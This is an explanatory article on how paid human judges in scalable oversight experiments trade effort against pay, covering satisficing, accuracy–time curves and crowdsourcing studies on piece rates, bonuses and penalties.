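# Effort, shortcuts and pay among the people who judge AI outputs in oversight experiments

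## What do oversight experiments measure when they pay people to check AI answers?

In an oversight experiment, paid participants, called judges, evaluate answers or arguments from an AI system, or a stand-in for one, with more knowledge than they have. Researchers compare the judges' verdicts with known correct answers and report how often the judges were right and how long they took.

The studies contribute to a field called scalable oversight. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the problem as how to reward an AI system correctly for behaviour that people cannot judge efficiently. Its example is a model that writes code for people who cannot tell whether the code will run just by reading it. Developers train models partly on human judgements, so a model can learn errors that judges make repeatedly.

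One influential design is called sandwiching. Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues built a research agenda around it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The model sits between two groups of people, non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand the task but need help to do it reliably or to supervise the model at it. The experts don't need that help, and their judgement supplies the standard. The non-experts work with the model, using the oversight method being tested, until they are convinced that the model performs well. Researchers then measure the method by the gap that remains between the non-experts' result and the experts' result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the same three roles for users who want software but can neither fully specify it nor check it. Where a question has a known answer,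 an answer key can replace the experts.

### A typical study

Suppose that Ruth, who has no training in chemistry, signs up on a website that offers small paid tasks. Her task is to judge an AI system's answer to a question. Two cups hold the same amount of water, one with dissolved sugar and the other with one unit of dissolved table salt for every sugar molecule in the first. Which freezes at the lower temperature? The AI answers that the sugar water does, and argues for half a page that sugar molecules, being much larger, do more to keep ice crystals from forming. This is wrong, because each unit of salt splits into two particles when it dissolves, and more particles lower the freezing point further. Ruth has a two-page chemistry primer and at most ten minutes. She clicks "accept" or "reject", earns 40 cents and moves on to the next question.

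The AI answers 20 of 40 questions correctly. Anyone who accepted every answer without checking would score 50%, which is the study's zero-effort baseline. Ruth judges 26 of the answers correctly, or 65%, and takes an average of one minute per question.

Her checking cost, meaning the time or money spent on one verdict, is therefore one minute or 40 cents at 65% accuracy. The accuracy figure matters, as a thought experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows. Two analysts receive an AI draft of a brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst did better, but she left both wrong figures for somebody else to find.

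A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of mistake, rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. Ruth would have scored 65% whether she accepted 18 of the 20 right answers and rejected 8 of the 20 wrong ones, or accepted 8 right answers and rejected 18 wrong ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) separates the two mistakes in its target for automated checkers, which is to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while keeping the share of right ones rejected under a small cap.

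### Why researchers want the accuracy and the time

Much of scalable oversight rests on the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Burns and colleagues noted in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that oversight methods typically exploit some special structure in a problem, such as evaluation being easier than generation. Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a strong enough judge could follow an argument they could never have come up with, and test whether it is consistent with itself and with facts that people can check. They also pointed out that people are slow and expensive compared with computers, which limits how many verdicts anyone can collect. AISI lists it as an open question whether giving judges more time to reflect helps or hurts training, since slower judges produce less data.

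Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it depends on the kind of answer. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, accepts that checking takes less effort where a bounded check exists, such as substituting a solution back into its equation. Research-level arguments have no such check, so the checker needs full competence in the subject. The *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describe verification as the slow step, since AI can now generate papers much faster than referees can review them. Better AI may not close that gap by itself. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), a single improvement to a generator yields many more plausible papers, each of which still needs its own check.

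A good estimate of what a human check costs and what it catches would be useful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) proposes also using these experiments to study how the most successful judges work, then training models to imitate them so that later models get better feedback. Ruth's minute at 65% looks like a small piece of evidence about how hard checking is, but it counts as such only if she was really trying.

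### Satisficing

Satisficing means stopping at an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. The word comes from Herbert Simon, who wanted to replace the perfectly calculating person of economic theory with someone who has limited information and limited ability to calculate. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he imagined a person selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives. The seller settles on an acceptable price, such as $15,000, and takes the first offer above it.

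In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) gave a general rule: people form an aspiration about how good an option they should find, and they stop searching at the first option that meets it. With experience, the aspiration rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. Simon did not consider this laziness, because working out exactly when to stop would require estimating the costs and returns of searching further, in a situation already too complex for that calculation. If the same holds for judges, one who keeps meeting arguments she cannot settle may gradually accept weaker reasons for choosing an answer.

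Jon Krosnick applied the idea to survey research. In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) observed that surveys often require a lot of mental effort for little apparent reward, and suggested that some respondents give a merely satisfactory answer. They listed possible signs of this, such as choosing the first or last option on a list and agreeing with a statement whatever its content. In the 1980 American survey they analysed, almost 10% of respondents rated all thirteen desirable qualities in a child as equally important.

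Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) describes two forms of satisficing. In the weak form, a person searches for an answer hastily, so the search or the weighing of what it turns up is incomplete or biased. In the strong form, the person doesn't search at all. Ruth would satisfice weakly if she read the opening lines about large sugar molecules, found them sensible and accepted the answer. She would satisfice strongly if she clicked "accept" on sight. A judge who did that throughout would perform at the zero-effort baseline. Weak satisficing can leave a judge's performance anywhere between that baseline and their best, so it can look much like the performance of someone who tried hard and found the task difficult.

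He said satisficing is more likely when a task is difficult, or when the person doing it has low ability or low motivation. The evidence from the 1980 survey was mixed. Respondents with more education varied their ratings more (a correlation of 0.25), which fits the claim about ability. Parents, who presumably cared more about the subject, varied their ratings no more than non-parents.

Oversight studies create two of these conditions on purpose, because they need hard questions and judges who lack the expertise to answer them. But both also cause honest mistakes. Krosnick and Alwin admitted that they had no clear-cut way to tell whether a respondent was satisficing. An oversight study's answer key helps only somewhat, because it shows which verdicts are wrong but not why.

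### The accuracy–time curve

Let a(t) be the accuracy that a given judge would reach on a given task after working on it carefully for t minutes. This is the judge's accuracy–time curve. The judge chooses a stopping time, t*, and the researcher sees only the point (t*, a(t*)), not the accuracy the judge would have reached by stopping earlier or continuing longer.

Psychologists have studied such curves for over a century under the name of the speed–accuracy tradeoff. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes the shape that researchers commonly fit to them. Accuracy stays at chance for a short time, rises quickly, then flattens towards a ceiling. Leaving out the initial delay, one can write

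a(t) = L − (L − g) × e^(−t/k)

where g is the accuracy from guessing, L is the ceiling and k sets the pace. After k minutes the judge has covered about 63% of the distance from g to L.

A second hypothetical judge, Omar, also scores 65% at a minute per question. Ruth has a ceiling of 65% and a k of 12 seconds, while Omar has a ceiling of 88% and a k of two minutes. Their curves are as follows.

| Minutes per question | Ruth's accuracy | Omar's accuracy |
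|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 65% | 74% |
| 5 | 65% | 85% |
| 10 | 65% | 88% |

Ruth has reached her capacity limit, the highest accuracy she can achieve with her skill, information and tools, however hard she tries. Omar stopped early and would have reached 85% in five minutes. If both stop after one minute, the study records the same 65% accuracy for each. Averaging the results of many judges does not remove the ambiguity. If half the judges are like Ruth and half are like Omar, the group averages 65% at one minute and 75% at five, and a researcher who has only the one-minute figure cannot work out the five-minute figure.

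Heitz makes the same complaint about psychology experiments that let people choose their own balance of speed and accuracy, where the average confounds their strategy with the difficulty of the task. Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009) make the broader point that researchers may mistake a pattern that comes from what people are trying to do for a limit on what they can do.

When judges choose their own stopping times, comparing the accuracy of their fast and slow verdicts does not recover the curve relating time to accuracy, because judges may spend longer on the questions they find hardest. Even among equally hard items, slow decisions can be less accurate than fast ones. *Incorporation of a cost of deliberation time in perceptual decision making* attributes this to people accepting weaker evidence the longer they have spent on a choice.

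The smooth formula is an idealisation, and much of the research behind it concerns choices that take under a second. A judge reading half a page of chemistry may stay at 50% for three minutes and then suddenly notice the flaw. Averaged over many questions, such jumps could still produce a rising curve, though perhaps not the one the formula predicts.

### Effort, skill, information and the capacity limit

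Effort is the time and attention a judge chooses to spend. Skill is what the judge can do with that effort, and information is what the study lets them see, such as Ruth's primer. Skill, information and any tools together determine the capacity limit, which is therefore specific to a particular judge in a particular set-up. Ruth's 65% might rise if somebody taught her some chemistry or gave her a better primer, so it isn't a limit on human checking in general.

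A *Course Handout* on resource allocation theory reproduces a graph of an older version of the distinction, which Norman and Bobrow published in 1975. Performance improves as a person puts more resources into a task, until the quality of the data limits it and the line goes flat. Most tasks have both a resource-limited range and a data-limited range. At one minute, putting in more resources would improve Omar's performance but not Ruth's.

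Recent models of AI-assisted work separate how much effort a checker spends from how well that effort finds errors. In Lijo's model, which borrows from search theory, finding an error that is present takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). If κ is five minutes, a five-minute check catches 63% of errors and a ten-minute check catches 86%. This formula has no capacity limit, since a checker who keeps looking eventually finds every error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar expression, 1 − e^(−αs), where s is effort on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is the worker's reliability at catching errors. Because effort cannot exceed 1, a worker with α = 1 catches at most 63% of errors, and one with α = 3 at most 95%.

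In their formula, detection depends only on the product of α and s, so a worker with α = 2 who makes half an effort catches the same 63% as a worker with α = 1 who tries as hard as possible. The detection rate alone therefore doesn't show how hard someone tried. Recording time helps a little, but a judge can spend five minutes with a question open while thinking about something else.

Huang and colleagues also assume that checking gets harder as it goes on. The first look catches the obvious errors, and later checks require redoing the calculation or asking a specialist. If that is right, a judge has the most reason to skip the work that would add the last few points of accuracy.

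### How studies pay their judges

Motivation is the only one of Krosnick's three conditions that a study can change without changing the questions or the judges. *The samplr package*, a paper on software for modelling human judgement, notes that people typically take longer over their judgements when instructions or incentives stress accuracy. Pay can therefore move t* along the curve, which would help Omar but not Ruth. In Lijo's model, a worker decides how long to check partly by considering the later consequences of missing an error. A wrong verdict about salt water has no later consequences for Ruth and Omar, so anything they gain or lose by it has to come from the terms of the study.

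A piece rate is a fixed payment for each item completed. At 40 cents a verdict, a judge who spends one minute on each question earns $24 an hour, while one who spends five minutes earns $4.80. Hourly pay depends only on the time worked. An accuracy bonus is extra pay that depends on whether verdicts match a known right answer. An attention check is any item or rule meant to detect people who are not reading or trying, such as a line in the middle of an argument that tells the judge to click "reject".

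## Which ways of paying reward care, and which reward speed or guessing?

A judge who cares only about money and time will spend longer on a verdict if the extra pay is worth more to her than the extra time. Let w be what she could earn per hour elsewhere and b the bonus for each correct verdict. If more care would raise her accuracy by Δa and take Δt longer, it pays only if

b × Δa > w × Δt

The reservation wage is the smallest wage for which a person will do a task. Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, used it to model work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In their model, the only drawback of working is the time it takes.

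Ruth gains almost nothing after her first minute, so Δa is close to zero and no realistic bonus would be enough to justify a second minute. A third invented judge, Mina, does gain from spending longer. She can guess in 5 seconds, skim in 60 seconds or work carefully for 240 seconds. The table shows her average hourly earnings under two schemes if she can judge as many items as she likes.

| How Mina works | Accuracy | Flat $0.40 per item | $0.10 per item plus $0.40 if correct |
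|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses (5 seconds) | 50% | $288 | $216 |
| Skims (60 seconds) | 65% | $24 | $21.60 |
| Works carefully (240 seconds) | 80% | $6 | $6.30 |

### Unlimited items

The accuracy bonus does little to reward care over guessing. In an hour, Mina gets 12 of 15 verdicts right if she works carefully and 360 of 720 right if she guesses. A bigger bonus would not help. If a bonus of b were her only pay, she would earn 360b an hour by guessing, 39b by skimming and 12b by working carefully, so guessing would pay 30 times as much as care at any value of b.

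Studies that pay per item limit the number of items to protect their budgets. In Horton and Chilton's model, a limit is needed even for honest work. If the piece rate and the time per item stay constant, each item is as worthwhile as the last, so a worker does either nothing or as much as the employer allows.

### A fixed number of items

Now suppose that Mina gets a fixed set of items, like Ruth's 40 questions. She can no longer use the time she saves to give more verdicts, so a saved minute is worth only what she could earn elsewhere, say $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute.

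Skimming takes 55 seconds longer than guessing, which costs her 18.3 cents, and raises her accuracy by 15 percentage points. It pays only if the bonus, b, is above 18.3 cents ÷ 0.15, or about $1.22, so she guesses when the bonus is 40 cents. Careful work takes another three minutes, which costs 60 cents, and adds another 15 points, so it pays only if b is above $4.00. She skims when b is between $1.22 and $4.00. The flat payment per item doesn't affect her choice, because she gets it whatever she decides.

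For a smooth accuracy–time curve, the judge stops when one more minute would add only as much expected bonus as that minute is worth, or b × a′(t) = w, where a′(t) is the slope of the curve. If Omar's time is also worth $12 an hour, his curve implies that he guesses at once for any bonus below about $1.05 per correct verdict. He spends one minute when the bonus is $1.74 and five minutes when it is $12.82.

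All these thresholds are proportional to w. Horton and Chilton estimated a median reservation wage of $1.38 an hour among workers doing a dull clicking task. With that reservation wage, Mina would skim for a bonus above 14 cents and work carefully for one above 46 cents. The same bonus can therefore lead one judge to work carefully while an equally skilled judge with a higher reservation wage guesses.

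The judge also has to know, or at least believe, that care will pay. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, built this into their model. Their worker chooses a level of quality, q, to maximise

p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base payment, c(q) is the cost of producing that quality, and the two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment. Suppose Mina wrongly thinks that she gets 77% right by skimming. She then expects only three more points from careful work, and the bonus would have to exceed $20 to persuade her. A fluent wrong answer that leaves her feeling sure could do exactly this.

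A fixed rate per item pays less per hour on items that take longer to do well, as Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. Their workers drew boxes around faces in photographs, some of which held many more faces than others. In an oversight study, the slow items are often the ones where the AI's mistake is hardest to find, so a judge paid per item has the most reason to hurry on the questions that matter most.

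### Penalties for errors

If Mina earns b for a correct verdict and loses b for a wrong one, the difference between them is 2b. She therefore needs a bonus only half as large as she would without penalties, about $0.61 to skim and $2.00 to work carefully. The average bonus researchers pay a careful Mina falls by more than half, from $3.20 per item at the $4.00 threshold without penalties to $1.20 at the $2.00 threshold with them.

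When items are unlimited, a penalty for wrong verdicts equal to the bonus for right ones makes guessing unprofitable, because gains and losses cancel out on average. Mina would still earn twice as much per hour by skimming as by working carefully, and the penalty would have to be more than one and a half times the bonus for careful work to pay better. Even a small base payment can make guessing profitable again. If she received 10 cents per item, plus 40 cents for a right verdict or minus 40 cents for a wrong one, she would make $72 an hour by guessing and $5.10 by working carefully.

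Penalties also expose the judge to bad luck. A careful Mina is wrong on one item in five and loses money each time, which may put her off joining the study. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a formula for balancing incentives against this risk. When a worker's tasks do not compete for effort, the best rate of performance pay for each is

α = B′ ÷ (1 + r × C″ × σ²)

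Here B′ is the value of a little more effort to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk, C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the noise in the measure of performance. An accept-or-reject verdict is a noisy measure of effort because a guess is right half the time. By this formula, researchers should tie pay less closely to each verdict than they would if they could observe effort directly.

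A penalty can also be lost time. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* describes an experiment on quick perceptual choices in which a long delay followed each wrong answer, so the best strategy was to be more cautious. If Mina earned a flat piece rate on unlimited items, a delay of just over six minutes after each error would make skimming better than guessing, and a delay of 20 minutes would make careful work the best choice. At $12 an hour, these delays would cost her the same $1.22 and $4.00 as before. She could avoid much of the penalty by doing something else while she waited.

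### Hourly pay

Hourly pay gives Mina no reason to rush, but it doesn't reward careful thought either, since she earns the same for a minute of checking as for a minute of staring at the screen. If the study pays $15 an hour and her next-best option pays $12, each extra hour leaves her $3 better off, so she would like the items to take as long as possible. This makes recorded time an even poorer guide to effort.

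Hourly pay becomes more useful in combination with an accuracy bonus. If the study pays h per hour, the time costs her only the difference between w and h, and the condition becomes

b × Δa > (w − h) × Δt

At $9 an hour, Mina would skim for a bonus above 31 cents and work carefully for one above $1.00. If her hourly pay (h) equals what an hour of her time is worth to her (w), any bonus favours care. If h is greater than w, she also gains by taking longer, so researchers need a time limit.

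Productivity targets can undo the benefit of hourly pay. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that some companies supplying labelling workers by the hour may set quotas to keep their prices competitive. A quota of 30 items an hour would give Mina two minutes for each item, when careful work takes her four.

### Rejection and access to future work

Even a flat payment can depend on performance. On Mechanical Turk, employers can reject a worker's submission, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating (the share of their submitted tasks that employers have accepted). Ho and colleagues describe ordinary flat pay there as "implicitly performance-based". They found that workers who were guaranteed payment for finding just one typing error caught 1.5 fewer errors on average than workers without that guarantee.

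Suppose Mina has 40 items at 40 cents each, with no bonus, and fears that the researcher might reject the whole batch, which would lose her $16. Guessing takes her 3 minutes 20 seconds and skimming takes 40 minutes. The extra time is worth $7.33 to her, so skimming is worthwhile if she thinks it lowers the chance of rejection by more than 46 percentage points. Careful work would take two hours longer than skimming, and that time is worth another $24. Because this is more than the whole payment, fear of rejection could get her to skim instead of guess, but it could not get her to work carefully.

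The prospect of losing future work can give workers more reason to be careful. If Mina thinks that careful work would lower her chance of rejection by a further 10 percentage points, being careful pays only if the future work she would lose after a rejection is worth more than $224. That is plausible for somebody who earns a living on the platform, but much less so for somebody trying it for an afternoon. Employers may be able to create this incentive without openly rejecting work. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes how platforms hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and remove workers who do badly on them.

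Two studies that advertise the same pay may offer judges quite different incentives. Promising to pay all judges regardless of their answers is kinder to them, but it removes one of their reasons to try.

### Do people behave like this?

Horton and Chilton tested their model of how much work people will do for pay by paying them to click back and forth between two bars on a screen, at a rate that fell with each block of clicks. People did less work when the pay was lower, as the model predicts. But they were insensitive to how long the task took, which the model predicts should matter just as much. Some seemed to be working towards a target, and preferred to stop at totals divisible by five cents.

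People can also be more careful than their rewards justify. In *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025) asked students to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Some worked in 60-second blocks, where answering faster gave them more chances to be right, while others worked in blocks of 40 trials and could take as long as they wanted. Across three experiments, every group was too cautious to get the most correct answers per minute.

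This evidence against the model is weaker than it looks. The students earned course credit, not money, and most choices took about a second, so they lost little by being too cautious. The researchers also excluded the 91 of 434 participants who scored below 60%. Some of them may have found the dots difficult, but the rule would also have removed almost anyone who guessed throughout. The remaining students were cautious, but this doesn't show that guessing was rare.

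In the experiment with long delays after errors, participants also began too cautiously. By the second half, their average balance of speed and accuracy was about right, though equal numbers of people were too hasty and too careful.

One explanation for excess caution is that people value being right. *Of monkeys and men*, a review of research on quick decisions, suggests that people may maximise some combination of accuracy and reward per minute. Let m be what a correct verdict is worth to Mina apart from the money. Extra care then pays if

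(b + m) × Δa > w × Δt

With a fixed set of items and no bonus, m would have to exceed $1.22 for her to skim and $4.00 to work carefully. A modest wish to be right could therefore get her to read the answer but not to check it.

Interest in the task works differently, by making judges mind the time less. Ho and colleagues allow the cost of good work to be negative for people who enjoy it or take pride in it. If Mina would give up $9 an hour to puzzle over chemistry, her interest affects her choice as much as being paid $9 an hour to do it would. Interest may fade over 40 questions, and it will vary between judges. A study that recruits people who like arguments may get more effort for the same money than one that recruits whoever is online.

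Honesty could matter too. *Preferences for Truth-telling* combined data from 90 experiments in which people could gain by misreporting something only they knew, such as the result of a private die roll. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and this share did not change much when the stakes were higher. Further experiments suggested that people told the truth mainly because they wanted to be honest and to be seen as honest.

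A judge who has agreed to read each argument and then clicks at random is breaking a promise, so these motives may discourage guessing. They probably do less to discourage skimming. Nobody has told Mina how much checking is enough, so she can read half a page in a minute, find it convincing and honestly report that she thinks it is correct.

Money could conceivably weaken these other motives, if people have them. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students did worse on IQ-test questions with a very small bonus than with none. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) compared 18 conditions in a large experiment and found no such harm from a very low piece rate. A small accuracy bonus is perhaps more likely to be useless than harmful, but neither experiment had people judge AI answers.

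### Paying for only part of the job

Researchers usually want more from judges than correct verdicts, such as written reasons, honest statements of confidence, or a warning when a question makes no sense. These are harder to score. Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed what happens when an employer can measure only some of what a worker does. If the tasks draw on the same limited attention, paying more for one gives the worker a reason to give the others less. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality. Critics of paying teachers by test scores similarly argue that teachers will neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of what is on the test.

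Their starkest example is a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing to her without it. The contractor enjoys working up to a certain number of hours and dislikes working beyond that. If she offers any bonus for punctuality, he puts all his effort into finishing on time, because attention to detail earns him nothing extra. If she pays a fixed wage, he still works the hours he enjoys and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he will follow her instructions. The fixed wage is therefore better, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

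Something similar could happen in an experiment on whether reading a debate between two AI systems helps people judge an answer. Suppose Mina gets a $4 bonus for each correct verdict and finds most of the answers online instead of reading the debates. Her accuracy would be high, but the researchers couldn't learn from it whether debate helps.

There is less reason to drop the bonus altogether here than in the example of the contractor's house. A correct verdict is useful data even without a good explanation, whereas the owner of the house gets nothing from punctuality alone. A fixed wage also makes sense only if the worker will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If Mina has no interest in chemistry and no fear of rejection, and she is paid a fixed amount for 40 items, she will guess on all of them.

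Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest making the competing activity less attractive instead of paying more for the desired one. Researchers could block web searches, or keep each question on the screen for four minutes before accepting a verdict. Mina would then save no time by skimming, and even a small bonus would favour care, unless she spent the four minutes on her phone. Another remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and those that are hard to measure to another. One group of judges could give verdicts for an accuracy bonus while a second group wrote explanations for a fixed fee.

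## What have crowdsourcing experiments found about pay, speed and quality?

A higher flat payment gives Mina a reason to judge more items, but not to judge each one more carefully. Mason and Watts found this pattern among real workers in 2009. In one experiment, which The Penn Gazette reported at the time, people put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. This was hard when traffic moved slowly, because the camera took pictures only two seconds apart. Across three levels of pay, people who were paid more did more sorting but were no more accurate.

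Mason and Watts suspected anchoring, the tendency to judge a number by comparing it with one seen earlier. They asked workers afterwards what the task should have paid. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) recount in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that the answers were higher than the actual pay and rose with it, so workers on the top rate felt no better rewarded than workers on the bottom rate. But Yin and colleagues also point out that the result doesn't need a psychological explanation, since a fixed payment per task rewards speed.

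The method of payment mattered more than the amount. Mason and Watts compared a piece rate with a quota, under which workers earned nothing until they had finished a bundle of tasks. The quota produced better work for less money, possibly because workers on a piece rate can do the easy parts, get paid and leave, while workers on a quota have to finish the hard parts too. A quota of 40 verdicts might not help an oversight study much, though, because judges can guess on the hard ones.

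### Paying by the item, by the minute or by the mark

In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues took their task from Planet Hunters, a website where volunteers look for signs of planets around other stars. Each item is a graph of one star's brightness over about 35 days. A planet passing in front of the star makes the line dip, and the volunteer draws a box around the dip. Some graphs contained artificial dips, so the researchers knew the right answers.

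They hired 356 people on Mechanical Turk and paid them by the graph, by the box or by the minute. Pay didn't depend on accuracy, and the researchers set the rates so that hourly earnings would be similar. The costs below follow from the wages and times they reported.

| Payment | Seconds per graph | Cost per graph | Share of boxes on a real dip | Share of real dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 3.3 cents | 66.0% | 45.4% |
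| 1.97 cents per box | 28 | 3.7 cents | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 4.6 cents | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| None (volunteers) | not comparable | none | 65.6% | 51.8% |

Workers paid per minute took over 60% longer than workers paid per graph, and were more accurate on both measures. They also cost 40% more per graph. They were idle 15% of the time, compared with 10% for those paid per graph, which explains only a small part of the difference in speed. Hettiachchi and colleagues similarly contrast Mechanical Turk's price per task with the hourly rates of labelling companies such as iMerit, which charged $6.12 an hour per worker.

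Paying per box led workers to find more real dips than paying per graph did, but also to mark more false ones. Workers paid per box drew 1.9 boxes per graph, while the other paid workers drew fewer than 1.4. Paying judges for each error they report in an AI's answers might similarly lead them to reject more correct answers.

On the hardest graphs, workers on the per-graph rate found by far the smallest share of the dips. This fits the worry that a fixed price per item encourages people to rush the items that take longest. The volunteers' accuracy fell less as the graphs got harder. This could reflect interest or knowledge, since some of them were keen amateur astronomers, but they also used a somewhat different version of the website.

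Mao and colleagues paid 4.53 cents per box in a pilot, more than twice what they paid later. Workers drew 1.96 boxes per graph in the pilot and 1.90 afterwards, and took almost the same time. The workers and dates differed, but the comparison is consistent with Mason and Watts's finding that the amount paid had little effect on how people worked.

### Bonuses for good work

None of those workers could earn more by being right. Ho and colleagues tested what happens when workers can. They gave an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 added spelling mistakes to 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk, who had all accepted the job for 50 cents. The researchers then offered some of them another dollar for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, promised others the dollar however they did, and told the rest nothing about a bonus.

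An unconditional one-dollar bonus and a bonus for accuracy each led workers to find about 1.3 more mistakes on average. The accuracy bonus was much cheaper because only about half the workers earned it. It cost 47 cents per worker, or 36 cents for each extra mistake found, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional bonus.

In a follow-up, people improved by similar amounts whether the bonus required finding 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found. A target of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. A five-cent bonus had no effect, and a 50-cent bonus produced most of the benefit. Each additional dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found.

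Ho and colleagues used this pattern to explain why earlier studies had found no benefit. Shaw, Horton and Chen had offered only 3 cents on top of 30, which may have been too little to notice.

Yin and colleagues paid workers a base of one cent, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for finding all five differences between two pictures. Another version of the experiment rewarded fast clicking. Each worker did two tasks in a row. When the bonus was the same for both, its size had no detectable effect on the quality of the work or the time workers spent on the puzzles. Ho and colleagues suggest that even the 4-cent bonus, at four times the base payment, might have been enough to get people's best effort.

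A second result from the same experiment makes this unlikely. Some workers had their bonus raised from 4 cents to 32 cents between the two puzzles. They spent about 95 seconds longer on the second puzzle than expected from the change in time among workers who stayed at 4 cents, and they found 0.3 more differences. Workers who stayed at 4 cents could evidently have tried harder, yet workers who received 32 cents for both puzzles did not do noticeably better than those who received 4 cents for both.

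Anchoring fits these results better. A bonus of four cents may look generous next to a base payment of one cent, while five cents may look trivial next to 50. If so, people respond to how a bonus compares with the other payments they have seen. That would conflict with the simple model of Mina's choice, in which the flat payment makes no difference and only the absolute size of the bonus matters.

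In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, the number of differences workers found fell by 0.6 more between the first puzzle and the second when their bonus was cut from 32 cents to 4 cents than when it was 4 cents both times. Judges who move from a well-paid practice round to a lower-paid main round might therefore take less care than judges who were on the lower rate all along. The effect is probably smaller among workers in general, because Yin and colleagues excluded the roughly one-fifth of workers who could not correctly say whether the second bonus was higher, lower or the same.

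### Effort-responsive tasks

A task is effort-responsive if trying harder produces better work. Ho and colleagues suspected that accuracy bonuses help only on such tasks, so they compared four tasks.

| Task | What one more minute went with | Effect of a $1 accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 0.42 more mistakes found | About 1.3 more found |
| Deciding whether pairs of pictures were identical | 0.17 more pairs right, out of 20 | Clear improvement |
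| Copying out handwriting | No significant change | No significant change |
| Transcribing speech in strong accents | No significant change | No significant change |

The middle column is also their test for whether a bonus is worth trying. A researcher runs a small pilot with fixed pay and plots each worker's time against the quality of their work. If slower workers do clearly better, the task is probably effort-responsive. If they do no better, a bonus will probably waste money.

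The bonus did not clearly improve accuracy on two of the tasks, for different reasons. People without a bonus already copied 95.2% of the handwriting correctly, so there was little left to improve. On one difficult page, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it, so the bonus may have helped slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance.

People transcribing accented speech got only 75.4% of the words right, which left plenty of room to improve. But offering them a dollar for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% made no detectable difference to their accuracy, either overall or on particular hard words. Ho and colleagues concluded that these workers might already have been doing as well as they could.

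The test costs little, but it compares different people with each other. Someone who spends longer on an article may also be more conscientious or better at spelling. With speech, the bias can go the other way. If the people who replay a clip most often find the accent hardest, slower workers will look no better even if replaying helps each of them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not prove cause and effect, and it covers only four tasks. Still, bonuses worked on both tasks where people who spent longer produced better work, and on neither of the other two.

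### What workers expect when nobody mentions a bonus

Ho and colleagues think a dollar offered unconditionally improved proofreading because workers were not sure they would receive it. A larger flat payment gives workers more to lose if the employer rejects their work.

This would explain why workers without a bonus did worse when the researchers guaranteed their pay for finding a single mistake. Half of the 1,000 proofreaders had this guarantee, and every article had a mistake before the third line, so they had no good reason to fear going unpaid. The guarantee lowered the number of mistakes found by 1.3 among workers who had been promised the extra dollar, but made no clear difference among those who could earn the accuracy bonus. They probably assumed that work good enough to earn the bonus would be accepted anyway.

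Mao and colleagues found signs of the same fear when they asked the planet-spotters why they had stopped. Many said they were unsure whether their work was good enough, and some did not want to risk a rejection.

These expectations could explain why extra flat pay improved the proofreading but not the picture sorting. Ho and colleagues suggest that the tasks in earlier studies were easy, or that the instructions had already shown workers what counted as acceptable. Workers who are unsure of the standard may do extra work to be safe, but those who know it have no reason to exceed it for more money.

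Workers may also have taken the guarantee that one mistake was enough as a sign that the employer didn't expect much. A comparison between two bonus targets supports this interpretation. Some workers had to find five mistakes, while others had to find 25% of the mistakes that other workers found, or about five in an article with 20. The workers with the target of five found 1.9 fewer mistakes. They got just as far through the article, so they hadn't just stopped at the fifth mistake. If stated standards matter this much, telling judges that an answer "should take about a minute" could reduce their effort even if their pay stayed the same.

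### Showing workers the right answers

Hettiachchi and colleagues tried several ways to improve work on their face-labelling task, in which each photograph held between one and 14 faces. They scored each photograph by how closely the workers' boxes overlapped with the correct ones. Workers paid at a rough average rate scored 73.7 out of 100.

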